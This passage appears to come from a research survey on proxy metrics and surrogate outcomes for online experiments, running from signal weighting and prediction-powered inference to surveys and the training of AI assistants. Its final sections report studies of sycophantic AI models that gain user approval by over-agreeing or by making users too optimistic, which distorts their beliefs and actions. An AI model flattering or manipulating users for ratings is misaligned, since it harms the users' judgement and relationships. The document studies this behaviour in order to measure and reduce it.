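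Provenzano then built a simulation that matched the archive and used it to measure each method's pair accuracy, the probability that the method puts two candidates in the right order. The simulation gave every correction the exact error covariances, so none could fail because of poor covariance estimates. Provenzano also repeated the simulation with no shared error, the condition the corrections were designed for, to see how they performed.

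| Treatment of shared error | Pair accuracy | Pair accuracy with no shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, correcting only for noise in the signal's own variance | 0.854 | 0.807 |
| Kept, no correction | 0.817 | 0.602 |
| Partly removed | 0.788 | 0.807 |
| Removed, ranking by predicted change in outcome per unit of signal | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Removed, ranking by predicted change per standard deviation of signal | 0.643 | 0.632 |

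A version that calculated a correlation with Netflix's total covariance estimator scored only about 0.42, in large part because it often gave no usable answer. This happened when its estimate of the true variance in profit effects was negative or too small. On the pairs it could order, its accuracy was about 0.68.

A method can also estimate each signal's alignment with little bias and still rank the signals badly. One correction estimated the true correlations with almost no bias, but it found only 35% of the five best signals, while the uncorrected method found 67%. Random errors that differ between signals affect the ranking, but an error that inflates every signal's estimate equally does not.

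The results on real decisions were weaker but in the same direction. Provenzano ranked the signals on half of the experiments, then measured the profit from launches based on each signal in the other half, using separate users for decisions and profits. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.25 with those profits, compared with 0.29 for the mildest correction and between 0.12 and 0.21 for the methods that fully removed the shared error. None of the differences from the uncorrected ranking was statistically significant. Measuring decisions and profits on the same users would have raised the uncorrected ranking's correlation from 0.25 to 0.56, so separate users were essential for the evaluation even in this archive.

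A few experiments in the archive had such large effects that, for the typical signal, all 262 experiments provided only about as much information as ten equally influential ones. The 69 candidate signals also overlapped heavily, because 55 were combinations of the other 14. The rank correlation fell from 0.65 for all the candidates to 0.50 for those 14 alone, and the interval around 0.50 included zero.

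Correction is still right when a company needs the size of a relationship and not just a ranking, for example to predict how much satisfaction an extra return visit will bring. It also works better for ranking as the outcome gets easier to measure. In the archive, only about 10% of the variance in the measured profit effects was real rather than noise, the same share as for life satisfaction in the feed example. In the simulation, ranking by predicted change per unit of signal after removing the shared error overtook the uncorrected method with 262 tests when that share was 60%, and with 50 tests when it was 95%. The share was at least 97.6% in the simulations Bibaut and colleagues used to test their estimators.

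The feed's operator has another reason to be cautious about leaving the shared error in. The platform's signals mostly described browsing and ordering, which lead to the purchases that produce profit, so it makes sense that correlations across customers were informative. But minutes watched and life satisfaction may correlate mainly because both depend on free time. The operator should run Provenzano's split-user check before assuming that the shared error helps. If the check is inconclusive, a sensible compromise is to correct for noise in the signal's own variance and reject any signal whose apparent benefit disappears when it is measured on separate users.

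### Blending the signal with the outcome

Many tests measure the outcome as well as the signal, but too imprecisely to decide on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, shows how to combine the two. The blended effect is

a × effect on signal + (1 − a) × effect on outcome,

and the company launches a change if this is significantly above zero. The best weights are approximately proportional to

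(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the true effects on the signal and the outcome. Ω is the same kind of table for individual users' values, and n is the number of users in each group, so 2Ω/n describes the sampling error. Γ lists the covariances of the true effects on the signal and the outcome with the true effects on the outcome. The number z is the launch threshold in standard errors. The power −1 means the inverse of the table in brackets, the matrix equivalent of dividing by it. Using the inverse reduces the weight of metrics that are noisy or that repeat each other's information.

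As n grows, the noise term shrinks to zero and all the weight moves to the outcome, because no signal can improve on an exact measurement. A stricter threshold increases the noise term, which shifts weight towards the more precise metric. If the company launches anything with a positive estimate, z is zero, and the problem is the same as choosing a portfolio with the outcome as one of the signals.

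In the feed example, with small tests and unrelated sampling errors, the best blend puts 77% of the weight on return visits and 23% on the satisfaction survey, with each measured in standard deviations of its true effects. The blend's quality is 0.48, compared with 0.40 for return visits alone and 0.32 for the survey alone. With 16 times as many users, the weight on return visits falls to 26%, the weight on the survey rises to 74%, and the blend's quality is 0.82. The survey alone would then have a quality of 0.80, so return visits add very little.

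Chou simulated programmes of 100 tests with between 1,000 and 20,000 users per group. With a correlation of 0.8 between true effects, the blend produced larger total gains than either metric alone at every size. Relying on the signal alone also risks more false launches. When a change has no effect on the outcome, a test of the outcome at the 5% level launches it 5% of the time, but the simulation's settings imply that a test of the signal would launch it about 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. The rate rises because larger tests detect more of the signal's movements, including those that do nothing for the outcome. With the blend, false launches become rarer as tests grow, because the blend gives the outcome more weight.

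Chou applied the method to 15 tests at Netflix with 50 versions in all, using clicks as the signal and plays as the outcome. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had a significant effect on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best blend put all the weight on clicks. The weight on plays rose to 48% at the typical size of 5 million users per group and to about 90% at 25 million. Splitting users hardly changed the estimated relationship between clicks and plays, so shared error was not a serious problem in these very large tests.

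At every size, the blend had the highest expected return, and clicks alone did better than plays alone. But Chou calculated those returns from a model fitted to the 15 tests, not from later launches. The exact percentages also depend on the units the company uses to measure clicks and plays.

Blending helps most when the outcome responds during the test, as plays do. Suppose life satisfaction shows only 7.4% of its final effect after two weeks, as in the earlier illustration. Its noise ratio would then rise about 180-fold, the quality of the survey would fall from 0.32 to 0.02, and almost all the weight would go to return visits.

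Chou also shows that, at the usual thresholds, a company gains more by running an additional well-powered test than by spreading the same users over its existing tests. With a better signal, it should run more, smaller tests. This advice is about the gains from launches, but small tests also leave noisier records with more shared error, so a company that follows it everywhere may find it harder to learn whether its signals still work.

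### When there are few past tests

The main obstacle for the feed is that too few tests measured life satisfaction. Even if the operator had 100 small tests and knew exactly how much noise they contained, the estimated correlation between the true effects on return visits and on satisfaction would have a standard error of about 0.39. That is too large to distinguish a useful signal with a correlation of 0.5 from a worthless one. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,500 such tests, or about 115 tests with 16 times as many users each.

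Sigerson and colleagues note that a company needs at least as many long-running tests as signals in its index, and that many organisations don't have enough relevant ones. Long-running tests are also a biased sample. Teams usually stop a test early if it shows a large benefit or obvious harm, so few of them cover the changes that matter most.

Hartog and colleagues' method, Experiment Reservoir Surrogate, is meant to make better use of a mixed archive. It predicts a new change's long-term effect directly from past long experiments that resemble it, so the company doesn't have to assume that every experiment in the archive is comparable. In tests on DoorDash's experiments, it gave more efficient estimates than the standard surrogate index. But a company with few long tests may not find any close matches.

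With so little data, searching through dozens of candidate signals mostly finds ones that matched satisfaction by chance. The operator would do better to start with three or four signals that have a plausible connection to satisfaction, put them on a comparable scale, and give them roughly equal weights. The operator can then use the past tests to remove any signal whose relationship to satisfaction is clearly the reverse of what was expected. Zito and colleagues found that the best components of their composite were common-sense measures of the part of the product under test, such as whether someone found a satisfying video on the home page, and that engineers already used many of them informally.

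Any set of weights eventually goes out of date. The company that Zito and colleagues studied refits its composite every five or six months, because the changes that teams test and the effects of those changes can shift, and because teams may learn to raise the composite without helping users. The operator should also compare any composite with the early reading of satisfaction itself, since the workshop's participants found that the short-term version of an outcome is often hard to beat.

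## Using early and partial readings of the outcome

People usually enter an experiment at different times, so some outcomes arrive well before others. The operator can use the outcomes that have arrived and rely on fast signals for everyone else. Chen gives the example of a retailer that adds customers to an email experiment evenly over four weeks and records who buys something within two weeks of joining. At week t, the retailer knows the outcomes only of customers who joined at least two weeks earlier. While customers are still joining, the known share of everyone enrolled so far is

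(t − 2) / t.

The share is 20% at week 2.5, a third at week 3 and half at week 4, when enrolment ends. It then rises steadily to 100% at week 6.

If the outcome is life satisfaction a year after joining, the formula becomes (t − 52)/t, and the known share reaches 20% at week 65. But this only works if users keep joining for more than a year. If the company enrols everyone in the first four weeks, all the outcomes arrive between weeks 52 and 56, so using partial outcomes saves a month at most.

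### Predicting for everyone, then correcting

A surrogate index predicts the slow outcome from several signals and background facts. The operator fits the prediction formula to the known outcomes, applies it to everyone enrolled, and compares the average predictions for the two feeds. In prediction-powered inference, the operator also checks the predictions against the known outcomes and corrects for the error.

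Suppose 10,000 users have joined and 2,000 of them have known outcomes. The formula predicts that the new feed raises satisfaction by 0.03 points among all 10,000. Among the 2,000, it predicts a gain of 0.05 points, but the actual gain is 0.06, so the prediction is 0.01 too low. Adding that 0.01 to the prediction for all 10,000 gives a corrected estimate of 0.04 points. An estimate from the 2,000 known outcomes alone would have been 0.06, but the signals indicate that the new feed happened to do better among those users than among the rest.

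The general formula is

estimate = known effect + λ × (predicted effect among everyone − predicted effect among users with known outcomes).

The example uses λ = 1, and setting λ to 0 would leave the predictions out. Chen tests a version called PPI++, which chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Chen splits the users into five parts and predicts each part with a formula fitted on the other four, so that no user's own outcome influences their prediction.

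If the users with known outcomes are a random sample of everyone enrolled, the formula's errors are the same on average in both groups. The correction then accounts for an effect that bypasses the signals, so the method doesn't need the surrogacy condition.

The improvement in precision depends on how well the signals predict the outcome. With two equal groups, a known share p, and signals that explain a share R² of the variation in outcomes, the variance is

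1 − (1 − p)R²

times what it would be with the known outcomes alone. In Chen's main simulation R² is about 0.6, so with 20% of outcomes known the variance falls by almost half and the confidence interval becomes 28% narrower. If signals explain only 4% of the variation in life satisfaction, the interval becomes less than 2% narrower.

An early answer to the satisfaction question is a better predictor. If every user answers it at 13 weeks, and any two answers from the same person correlate at 0.65, the early answers explain 42% of the variation in the later ones and make the interval 19% narrower. But most of that gain comes from pre-existing differences between people, which the operator could remove by adjusting for an answer given before the change. After that adjustment, the 13-week answers make the interval only another 6% narrower.

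Chen also simulated the retailer's calendar, with 10,000 customers by the end, a true effect of 0.15 and signals that met the surrogacy condition. The 95% confidence intervals had these average widths:

| Week of decision | Known share | Known outcomes only | Corrected predictions | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20% | 0.350 | 0.254 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.248 | 0.192 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.175 | 0.147 | 0.096 |
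| 5 | 75% | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.096 |

The corrected method saves about half a week, because its interval at week 2.5 is as narrow as the interval the known outcomes alone would give at week 3. The index is more precise at week 2.5 than the complete outcomes are at week 6, so a company that trusts the surrogacy condition can decide three and a half weeks earlier.

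### Violations too small to detect

Chen then let part of the effect bypass the signal. When 20% of the effect bypassed it, the index's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time. At 40%, they contained it only 2% of the time. The corrected intervals still contained it about 95% of the time.

An operator can check for this by calculating both estimates and distrusting the index if they differ by more than chance would explain, but this check can miss a serious error. With 10,000 users, 20% of outcomes known and 20% of the effect bypassing the signal, the index is off by about 0.037. That is 1.5 times its standard error of 0.025, enough to make its confidence intervals unreliable. Because the corrected estimate is much noisier, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.045. The index's error is only 0.8 times that, so the check detects it just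 14% of the time.

Chen found a range of violations that the test detects less than half the time, even though they push the index's coverage below 90%. With 10,000 users, these are violations in which about 9% to 37% of the effect bypasses the signal. With 100,000 users, the range is about 3% to 16%. A larger sample therefore shifts the range towards smaller violations but does not eliminate it.

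Using the test to choose between the methods doesn't solve the problem. If the operator reports the index's interval whenever the test finds nothing, coverage is only about 70%, whether 20% or 40% of the effect bypasses the signal. Chen recommends choosing the corrected method as the main analysis before seeing the data, unless there is independent evidence for the surrogacy condition.

Errors in a signal matter less for launch decisions than for estimates. In simulated programmes of 200 small experiments whose signals met the surrogacy condition, launching on significant positive results from the corrected method missed 74% of the available gains, while launching on those from the index missed 40%. When Chen made a tenth of the experiments sign reversals, the corrected method missed 72% and the index 55%. But using the index then also led to about three harmful launches per programme, compared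 with 0.35 for the corrected method. An operator who cares more about avoiding harm than about catching every improvement might reasonably prefer the corrected method.

### Two marketing experiments

In the Hillstrom email experiment with 64,000 customers, an index that predicted purchases from visits to the retailer's website missed a quarter of the emails' effect on purchases. Emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%, and about 6.2% of all visitors bought something. Multiplying the extra visits by that rate predicts an increase of 0.37 percentage points in the share of customers who bought, but the true increase was 0.50 points. The index could not account for the higher purchase rate among visitors who had received an email, which was 6.4% compared with 5.4% for other visitors.

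The corrected method was almost unbiased in this experiment, but its typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of using the known purchases alone, because visits only weakly predict purchases.

The pattern was similar in data on 14 million users from the advertising company Criteo, where the index missed 49% of the effect. Chen drew smaller samples from the data, treated 20% of the outcomes as known, and checked how often each interval contained the result of the full experiment.

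| Users | Index interval correct | Corrected interval correct | Test raises a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 90% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 66% | 85% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 94% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 95% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

With 300,000 users, the index's interval was always wrong and the test usually gave no warning.

The corrected method also did poorly in the two smallest samples, because purchases were rare. Only 15% of users were in the control group, a fifth of those had known outcomes, and 0.19% of control users bought something. A sample of 30,000 therefore contained fewer than two known control buyers on average, too few for a standard confidence interval. The same problem would arise with a rare harm, such as users deleting their accounts, but not with life satisfaction ratings. The operator should count known events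 in each group before relying on the method.

### When early entrants differ from later ones

The first outcomes come from the people who joined first, who may not be a random sample. For example, if users enter an experiment when they next open the app, most of the heavy users will enter in the first week.

Chen simulated two kinds of drift with 20% of outcomes known. In one, the mix of people and the average effect both changed during enrolment. In the strongest case, the known outcomes alone underestimated the effect by 47%, while the corrected method underestimated it by 5%. The index stayed nearly unbiased because the relationship between signals and outcomes hadn't changed. Operators can check for this drift by comparing the background facts and early signals of people who joined in different weeks, and can reweight the early entrants to match everyone else.

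In the other simulation, the effect grew during enrolment without changing the signal. The corrected method underestimated the overall effect by 34%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 57% of the time. The index did worse. When Chen chose the known outcomes at random from all entrants, the corrected intervals again contained the true value about as often as they should. A real operator can't do that before the later outcomes arrive, so an early result may describe only the early entrants. Feeds are vulnerable to this because the available posts change with seasons, elections and news.

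### Updating a forecast as the outcome unfolds

Some outcomes arrive gradually for everyone, such as the 60 days of listening that Spotify's podcast recommender is meant to forecast. Zhang and colleagues treat choosing which shows to recommend as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm tries several options and increasingly favours the ones that do best. Ordinary bandit algorithms learn slowly in this setting because each result takes 60 days to arrive.

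Their method starts with a forecast based on the complete histories of older shows. Those histories reveal how much shows differ and how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. In the Spotify data, listeners who discovered a show listened to it on an average of about three of the 60 days. Suppose shows' true 60-day averages have a standard deviation of 1 day and correlate at 0.8 with their true first-week averages. If a new show's first week is one standard deviation above normal, and enough people have listened to measure that precisely, the forecast rises from 3 to 3.8 days. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6.

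With fewer listeners, the good first week may be partly luck. If half the variation in measured first weeks is noise, the same reading raises the forecast only to 3.4 days and leaves a standard deviation of 0.82. More listeners would reduce the standard deviation towards 0.6, but getting below that requires more days of listening.

The algorithm updates these forecasts daily. To choose a recommendation, it draws a random value from each show's forecast and picks the show with the highest draw. This technique, called Thompson sampling, lets the algorithm keep trying shows whose forecasts are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the algorithm's expected losses that shrinks in proportion to how much early data can narrow the forecast. In the example, measuring the first week precisely would reduce the limit by 40% compared with waiting for complete results.

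In simulations with 200 shows, the method did only slightly worse than an algorithm that could see all 60 days immediately. Until the first complete results arrived on day 60, an algorithm that waited for them did about as badly as one that used only next-day returns. In simulations that replaced one of 60 available shows every day, waiting never helped, and the daily forecasts had less than half the losses of waiting or of using only next-day returns.

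When Zhang and colleagues replaced the starting forecast with one that assumed no knowledge of older shows, the method did no better than waiting. McDonald and colleagues found in the first version of *Impatient Bandits* (2023) that shows within a category also differ widely in how well they keep listeners, so a show's category can't substitute for knowledge of older shows. To build a comparable forecast, the operator of a feed would need complete satisfaction histories from many past changes, which few companies have.

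In Spotify's A/B test, recommendations of new shows led to over 50% more listening days with the new version than with the old one. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that a user would try them, multiplied by the expected number of listening days afterwards. For new shows, the old version used a standard value for expected listening days, while the new version used the updated forecast. Both recommended new shows about equally often, so the gain came from choosing better ones and matching them to the right people. But the test used the average forecast and did no deliberate exploration, so it supports the forecasting but doesn't show whether Thompson sampling helps with real users. After further tests, Spotify adopted the forecasts for all users.

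### When the change is permanent

*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2023) shows that when a change is permanent, a surrogate index instead estimates the effect of a temporary change that ends when the operator measures the signals. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus propose using the short experiment to learn how users move between states under each version, then projecting those movements forward with a Markov model, in which a user's next state depends only on their current state and the version they have.

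Suppose there are two states, sleeping well and sleeping badly. On the old feed, 10% of good sleepers start sleeping badly each month and 30% of bad sleepers recover, so the share of bad sleepers is stable at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. The new feed lowers the first rate to 8%. After one month, the share of bad sleepers is

0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 23.5%.

If good sleepers are 1 point more satisfied than bad sleepers, average satisfaction has risen by 0.015 points. If the rates stay the same, the share of bad sleepers eventually settles at 0.08/(0.08 + 0.30), or 21.1%, and satisfaction is 0.039 points higher.

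A surrogate index that uses sleep after one month would be estimated from past users of the old feed, among whom differences in sleep shrink by 40% a month. The index would therefore predict almost no effect after a year. That prediction would be correct if the company restored the old feed after one month.

The Markov model needs neither the surrogacy condition nor past data linking signals to outcomes, but it makes strong assumptions. The states must include everything about users' past that affects what happens next, and the movements between states measured in the short experiment must continue. Tran and colleagues allow overall levels to change if the change is the same for both groups. But if people sleep better only while the new feed is unfamiliar, the model will project a lasting benefit that doesn't exist.

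Projecting the final effect from an early reading also magnifies any error in that reading, especially for slow outcomes. In the sleep example, the final effect is 2.6 times the one-month effect. If life satisfaction takes 26 weeks to show 63% of an effect, the final effect is about 26 times the one-week effect, so projecting from one week multiplies the error by about 26. In practice, the multiplier would also be uncertain, because a short experiment can't measure the response time well.

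Tran and colleagues combine a model of users' future outcomes with a model of how often users reach each state, so that one can compensate for errors in the other. This helps with errors in fitting the models, but not if the states omit relevant information or the way users move between them changes. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) develops the approach further. The approach is most promising when users settle into states that the company logs frequently, such as active and lapsed subscriptions.

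### Learning how effects usually change

Companies that have run many long experiments can use them to learn how effects typically grow or fade. Hartog and colleagues did this at DoorDash, predicting the effect on day 55 from daily effects on days 6 to 19. Their method finds past experiments whose early effects followed a path similar to the new experiment's, then fits a formula relating the early effects in those past experiments to the later effect.

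Suppose orders rise by 10% between the early period and day 55 because of the season, while the effects of similar past changes fell by 30%. Given an early gain of 100 orders, a formula fitted to order totals would predict a gain of 110 at day 55, while one fitted to past effects would predict 70. The DoorDash data support making this distinction, because effects and control-group averages followed significantly different trends.

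Matching experiments also seemed worthwhile. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the relationship between early and late effects in the 50 closest matches differed significantly from that in the rest. The method typically used about a quarter of the archive. Hartog and colleagues tested it as a company would use it, training on earlier experiments and predicting the next 50. Its errors were smaller than those of two versions of the surrogate index that used group averages. They had no user-level data, so they couldn't compare it with an index fitted to individual users.

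The theory behind the method assumes that experiments are large enough for sampling error to be negligible. That may be reasonable for orders, but it isn't for life satisfaction. The sampling errors in a user group's early and late answers are correlated, so a formula fitted to small experiments could reflect persistent noise rather than a persistent effect.

### Matching the method to the delay

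The best method depends mainly on which outcomes are missing and why.

| Pattern of delay | Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are known for early entrants while others are still joining | Prediction-powered inference | Early entrants resemble later ones, and each group has enough known outcomes |
| Each person's outcome builds up in stages | Forecasts updated daily | Complete histories of many similar items |
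| The change is permanent and its effect is still growing | Markov model | States that capture the relevant past, and stable movements between them |
| Similar past experiments ran long enough | Matching to an archive | Many large, long experiments |

For a feed that affects satisfaction over a year, the operator probably can't meet the requirements of the last three methods at first. Prediction-powered inference is more realistic if users join the experiment over a long period, but the operator still can't use it until the first year-long answers arrive. Until then, the operator could make provisional launches based on 13-week answers and keep a randomly chosen group on the old feed. As year-long answers arrive, the operator can use them to correct those decisions and will also have its first complete histories for the other methods.

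## Surveys and later judgements as signals

While waiting a year for answers about life satisfaction, the operator can ask users narrower questions. Users can rate a video as soon as it ends, report that evening whether their time on the feed was worth it, and report a few days later whether they regret that time. They can also set a goal, such as getting to bed by eleven, and report their progress after a month. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

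| Signal | Speed | Noise | Coverage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one item | Seconds | Low for the item, high for the feed as a whole | A few items, from users who like rating things | Favours whatever pleases at once |
| "Was this worth your time?" | Minutes to a day | Moderate, because mood affects answers | Sampled users who answer | Misses people who left annoyed |
| Regret | Days to weeks | Higher, because people forget and other things happen | Fewer users, because they must respond to a later message | Misses harms that people haven't noticed |
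| Progress on a stated goal | Weeks to months | Highest, because work and health also matter | Only users who state a goal | Easy goals and flattering reports |

Asking later gives people time to notice lost sleep or a wasted evening, but the feed then accounts for less of the variation in their answers. Suppose a new feed changes item ratings by 0.05 SD and progress on goals by 0.02 SD. Detecting the change in ratings would take about 6,300 people per group, and detecting the change in progress about 39,000, by the formula used earlier for life satisfaction.

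The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends relying first on the settings users choose themselves. Where those are missing, it suggests looking at which accounts people follow, surveying users, or predicting the preferences of people who haven't answered. It also recommends outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences.

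Settings may be the best evidence about the people who use them, but few people do. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* reports that recommender operators at a 2020 workshop said only 1% or 2% of their users adjust a control. Even if ten times as many did, the default ranking would determine what most people see, so the operator needs a signal that covers everyone.

### From a few answers to a ranking

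A model can extend a small survey to all users. The operator asks a random sample of users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict their answers from the post and the user's history. The ranking formula can then combine the predicted answer for any user and any post with the predicted chance of a click.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of clicking on post A and a 30% chance of saying in a survey that it was worth their time. For post B, the chances are 12% and 70%. Ranking by clicks puts A first. If the formula adds w times the chance of a positive survey answer to the chance of a click, B ranks first once w exceeds 0.2. The operator can choose w with the methods for weighting signals from past experiments.

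The model has far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from. If 10 million people use the feed each day, the operator surveys 1% of them, and 5% of those answer, the model gets 5,000 answers a day. Asking more often may not help for long, because people tire of surveys and stop responding. With so few answers, the model may learn which kinds of post people generally value without learning much about individual tastes.

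The operator also has to keep surveying users after launch, because the new ranking favours posts that the model predicts users will rate highly, including some that it overrates. If the model predicted that users would call 70% of the top posts worth their time, but they call only 55% worth it, the operator needs to retrain the model.

Predicted answers are a poor test of whether the new ranking is better, because the operator designed the ranking to raise them. The operator should compare actual answers from random samples of users on each feed. The correction method for partly known outcomes can still use the predictions to make that comparison more precise. If 1% of users answer and the predictions explain 20% of the variation in answers, the confidence interval becomes about 10% narrower, provided the people who answer resemble everyone else.

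### What YouTube and Facebook did

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) used interviews, public posts and financial reports to reconstruct how two platforms put surveys into their rankings. YouTube had previously maximised watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, had argued that people are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. In 2016 alone, engineers found about 150 small changes that increased watch time, some by as little as 0.2%.

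By then YouTube had also started asking users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations. Google later explained that people who watch longer don't necessarily have a better experience. In 2019 YouTube engineers described a ranking system with separate objectives for engagement, such as clicks, and for satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. But a like is also a quick reaction, so the satisfaction objectives measured less than their name suggests.

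Facebook connected its survey to well-being more explicitly. In December 2017 two of its researchers cited studies suggesting that interacting with friends online can be good for people, while passive scrolling may make them feel worse. The next month Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on or off the platform. It also built a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions, and ranked those posts higher.

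Facebook estimated that related changes to its video recommendations, along with other quality changes, cut time spent on the platform by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or roughly 50 million hours a day. YouTube also accepted a temporary fall in watch time when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. Companies will therefore sometimes give up engagement for another goal, but these examples don't show that users became better off.

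Neither company had published evidence of that when Stray was writing. Facebook hadn't reported whether the number of meaningful interactions rose, or whether people who had more of them became more satisfied with their lives. Its case for a benefit therefore rested on earlier research into active and passive use, not on any test of the new ranking.

### Missing answers and rare harms

A larger survey doesn't correct a bias in who answers. Suppose 60% of users on both feeds think their time was well spent. On the old feed, 10% of users answer the survey, whether or not they are satisfied. On the new feed, satisfied users still answer at that rate, but dissatisfied users close the app sooner and only 8% of them answer. The survey then shows about 65% satisfaction on the new feed and 60% on the old one, even though satisfaction is the same on both.

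In this example the overall response rate falls from 10% to 9.2%, which the operator should treat as a warning. But equal response rates wouldn't prove the survey was unbiased, because different kinds of people might be answering on each feed. It helps to contact a random sample outside the app, including people who have stopped using it. Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer as often as once a day, which would show how their opinions change as the algorithm adapts. The operator would still have to assign panel members to the two feeds at random to learn what the new feed does.

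Even a survey with no such bias can miss rare harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In the most severe category, it found a risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000.

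A survey of 1,000 random conversations has an 85% chance of including no severe case of distorted action. If every user in such a case gave a rating of 0 instead of 7, the average rating would fall by about 0.001 points. Detecting a doubling in the rate of severe cases would take about 140,000 conversations in each group, even if users recognised every case.

Automated classifiers can check far more conversations than a survey can, but they make mistakes too. If a harm occurs in 1 in 6,000 conversations, a classifier that wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about six false alarms for every real case. Classifiers are therefore better for finding conversations that need closer study than for measuring exactly how common a harm is.

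### Approval of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also turn a limited number of human judgements into a signal that covers every answer. A preference model learns to predict raters' choices between candidate answers, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. Developers now also use other training data, including examples based on written principles, but Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central.

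These judgements usually come before anyone has acted on the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tracked 2,302 people in the UK to see what happened afterwards. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies or interests with it. About 95% completed a second survey two to three weeks later.

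By then, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. But their well-being was no better than the control group's. Discussing a problem rather than hobbies lowered a combined well-being score by 0.09 immediately afterwards. At the second survey, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

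Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so it can't show whether these conversations are better than no conversation. It also tested only one conversation per person, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful advice. Still, the results cast doubt on using the share of people who follow an assistant's advice as a signal that the advice helped.

Asking people whether the advice helped may not solve this problem. People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, but the gap was just as large in the group that had discussed hobbies. Following the advice may have helped in both groups. The people who followed it may also have been more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

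### When people prefer the worse answer

An assistant can gain approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people on questions about personal decisions and conflicts. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

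Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants read an answer about an imagined conflict.

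Across these experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained an assistant on those ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to make peace. Anderson and colleagues mention that OpenAI has had to roll back updates that made its models too flattering.

The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. Their intentions could also fade once they cooled down. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a later study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that longer exposure to sycophantic advice can affect people's satisfaction with their social lives. The 49% figure may be out of date, because newer models seem to be less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it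 hasn't disappeared.

### Ratings before and after acting

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions had a higher rate of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that a distortion had actually occurred. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and said it didn't sound like them. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have made a judgement or taken an action that went against their own values, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

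This is weaker evidence for later ratings than it appears. The researchers identified distorted actions partly from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. They also saw only what users wrote in the same conversation, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision but didn't come back to say so. Users who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical either.

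The finding about false beliefs shows a more basic limit of later judgements. Someone who wrongly believes a neighbour is spying on them won't regret a conversation that confirmed it. Waiting longer before asking would help only if something changed their mind.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model favours answers that encourage harmful deference. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that could draw an assistant into giving such answers, for example because the user asks what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then had Claude generate 32 answers to each and selected those that a standard preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers, which optimises harder for the model's score, did not substantially raise or lower the share that encouraged deference. So the preference model was less biased towards these answers than the raw ratings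 would suggest, but it also did little to discourage them.

### Training on hindsight

Training can use delayed judgements without waiting for real consequences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate what would happen if the user acted on the advice, show the result to an evaluator, and then ask for a rating.

An assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a television has a 10% chance of meeting a shopper's needs. Buying it is worth +1 to the shopper if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant persuades the shopper that the chance is 90%, the purchase seems to be worth

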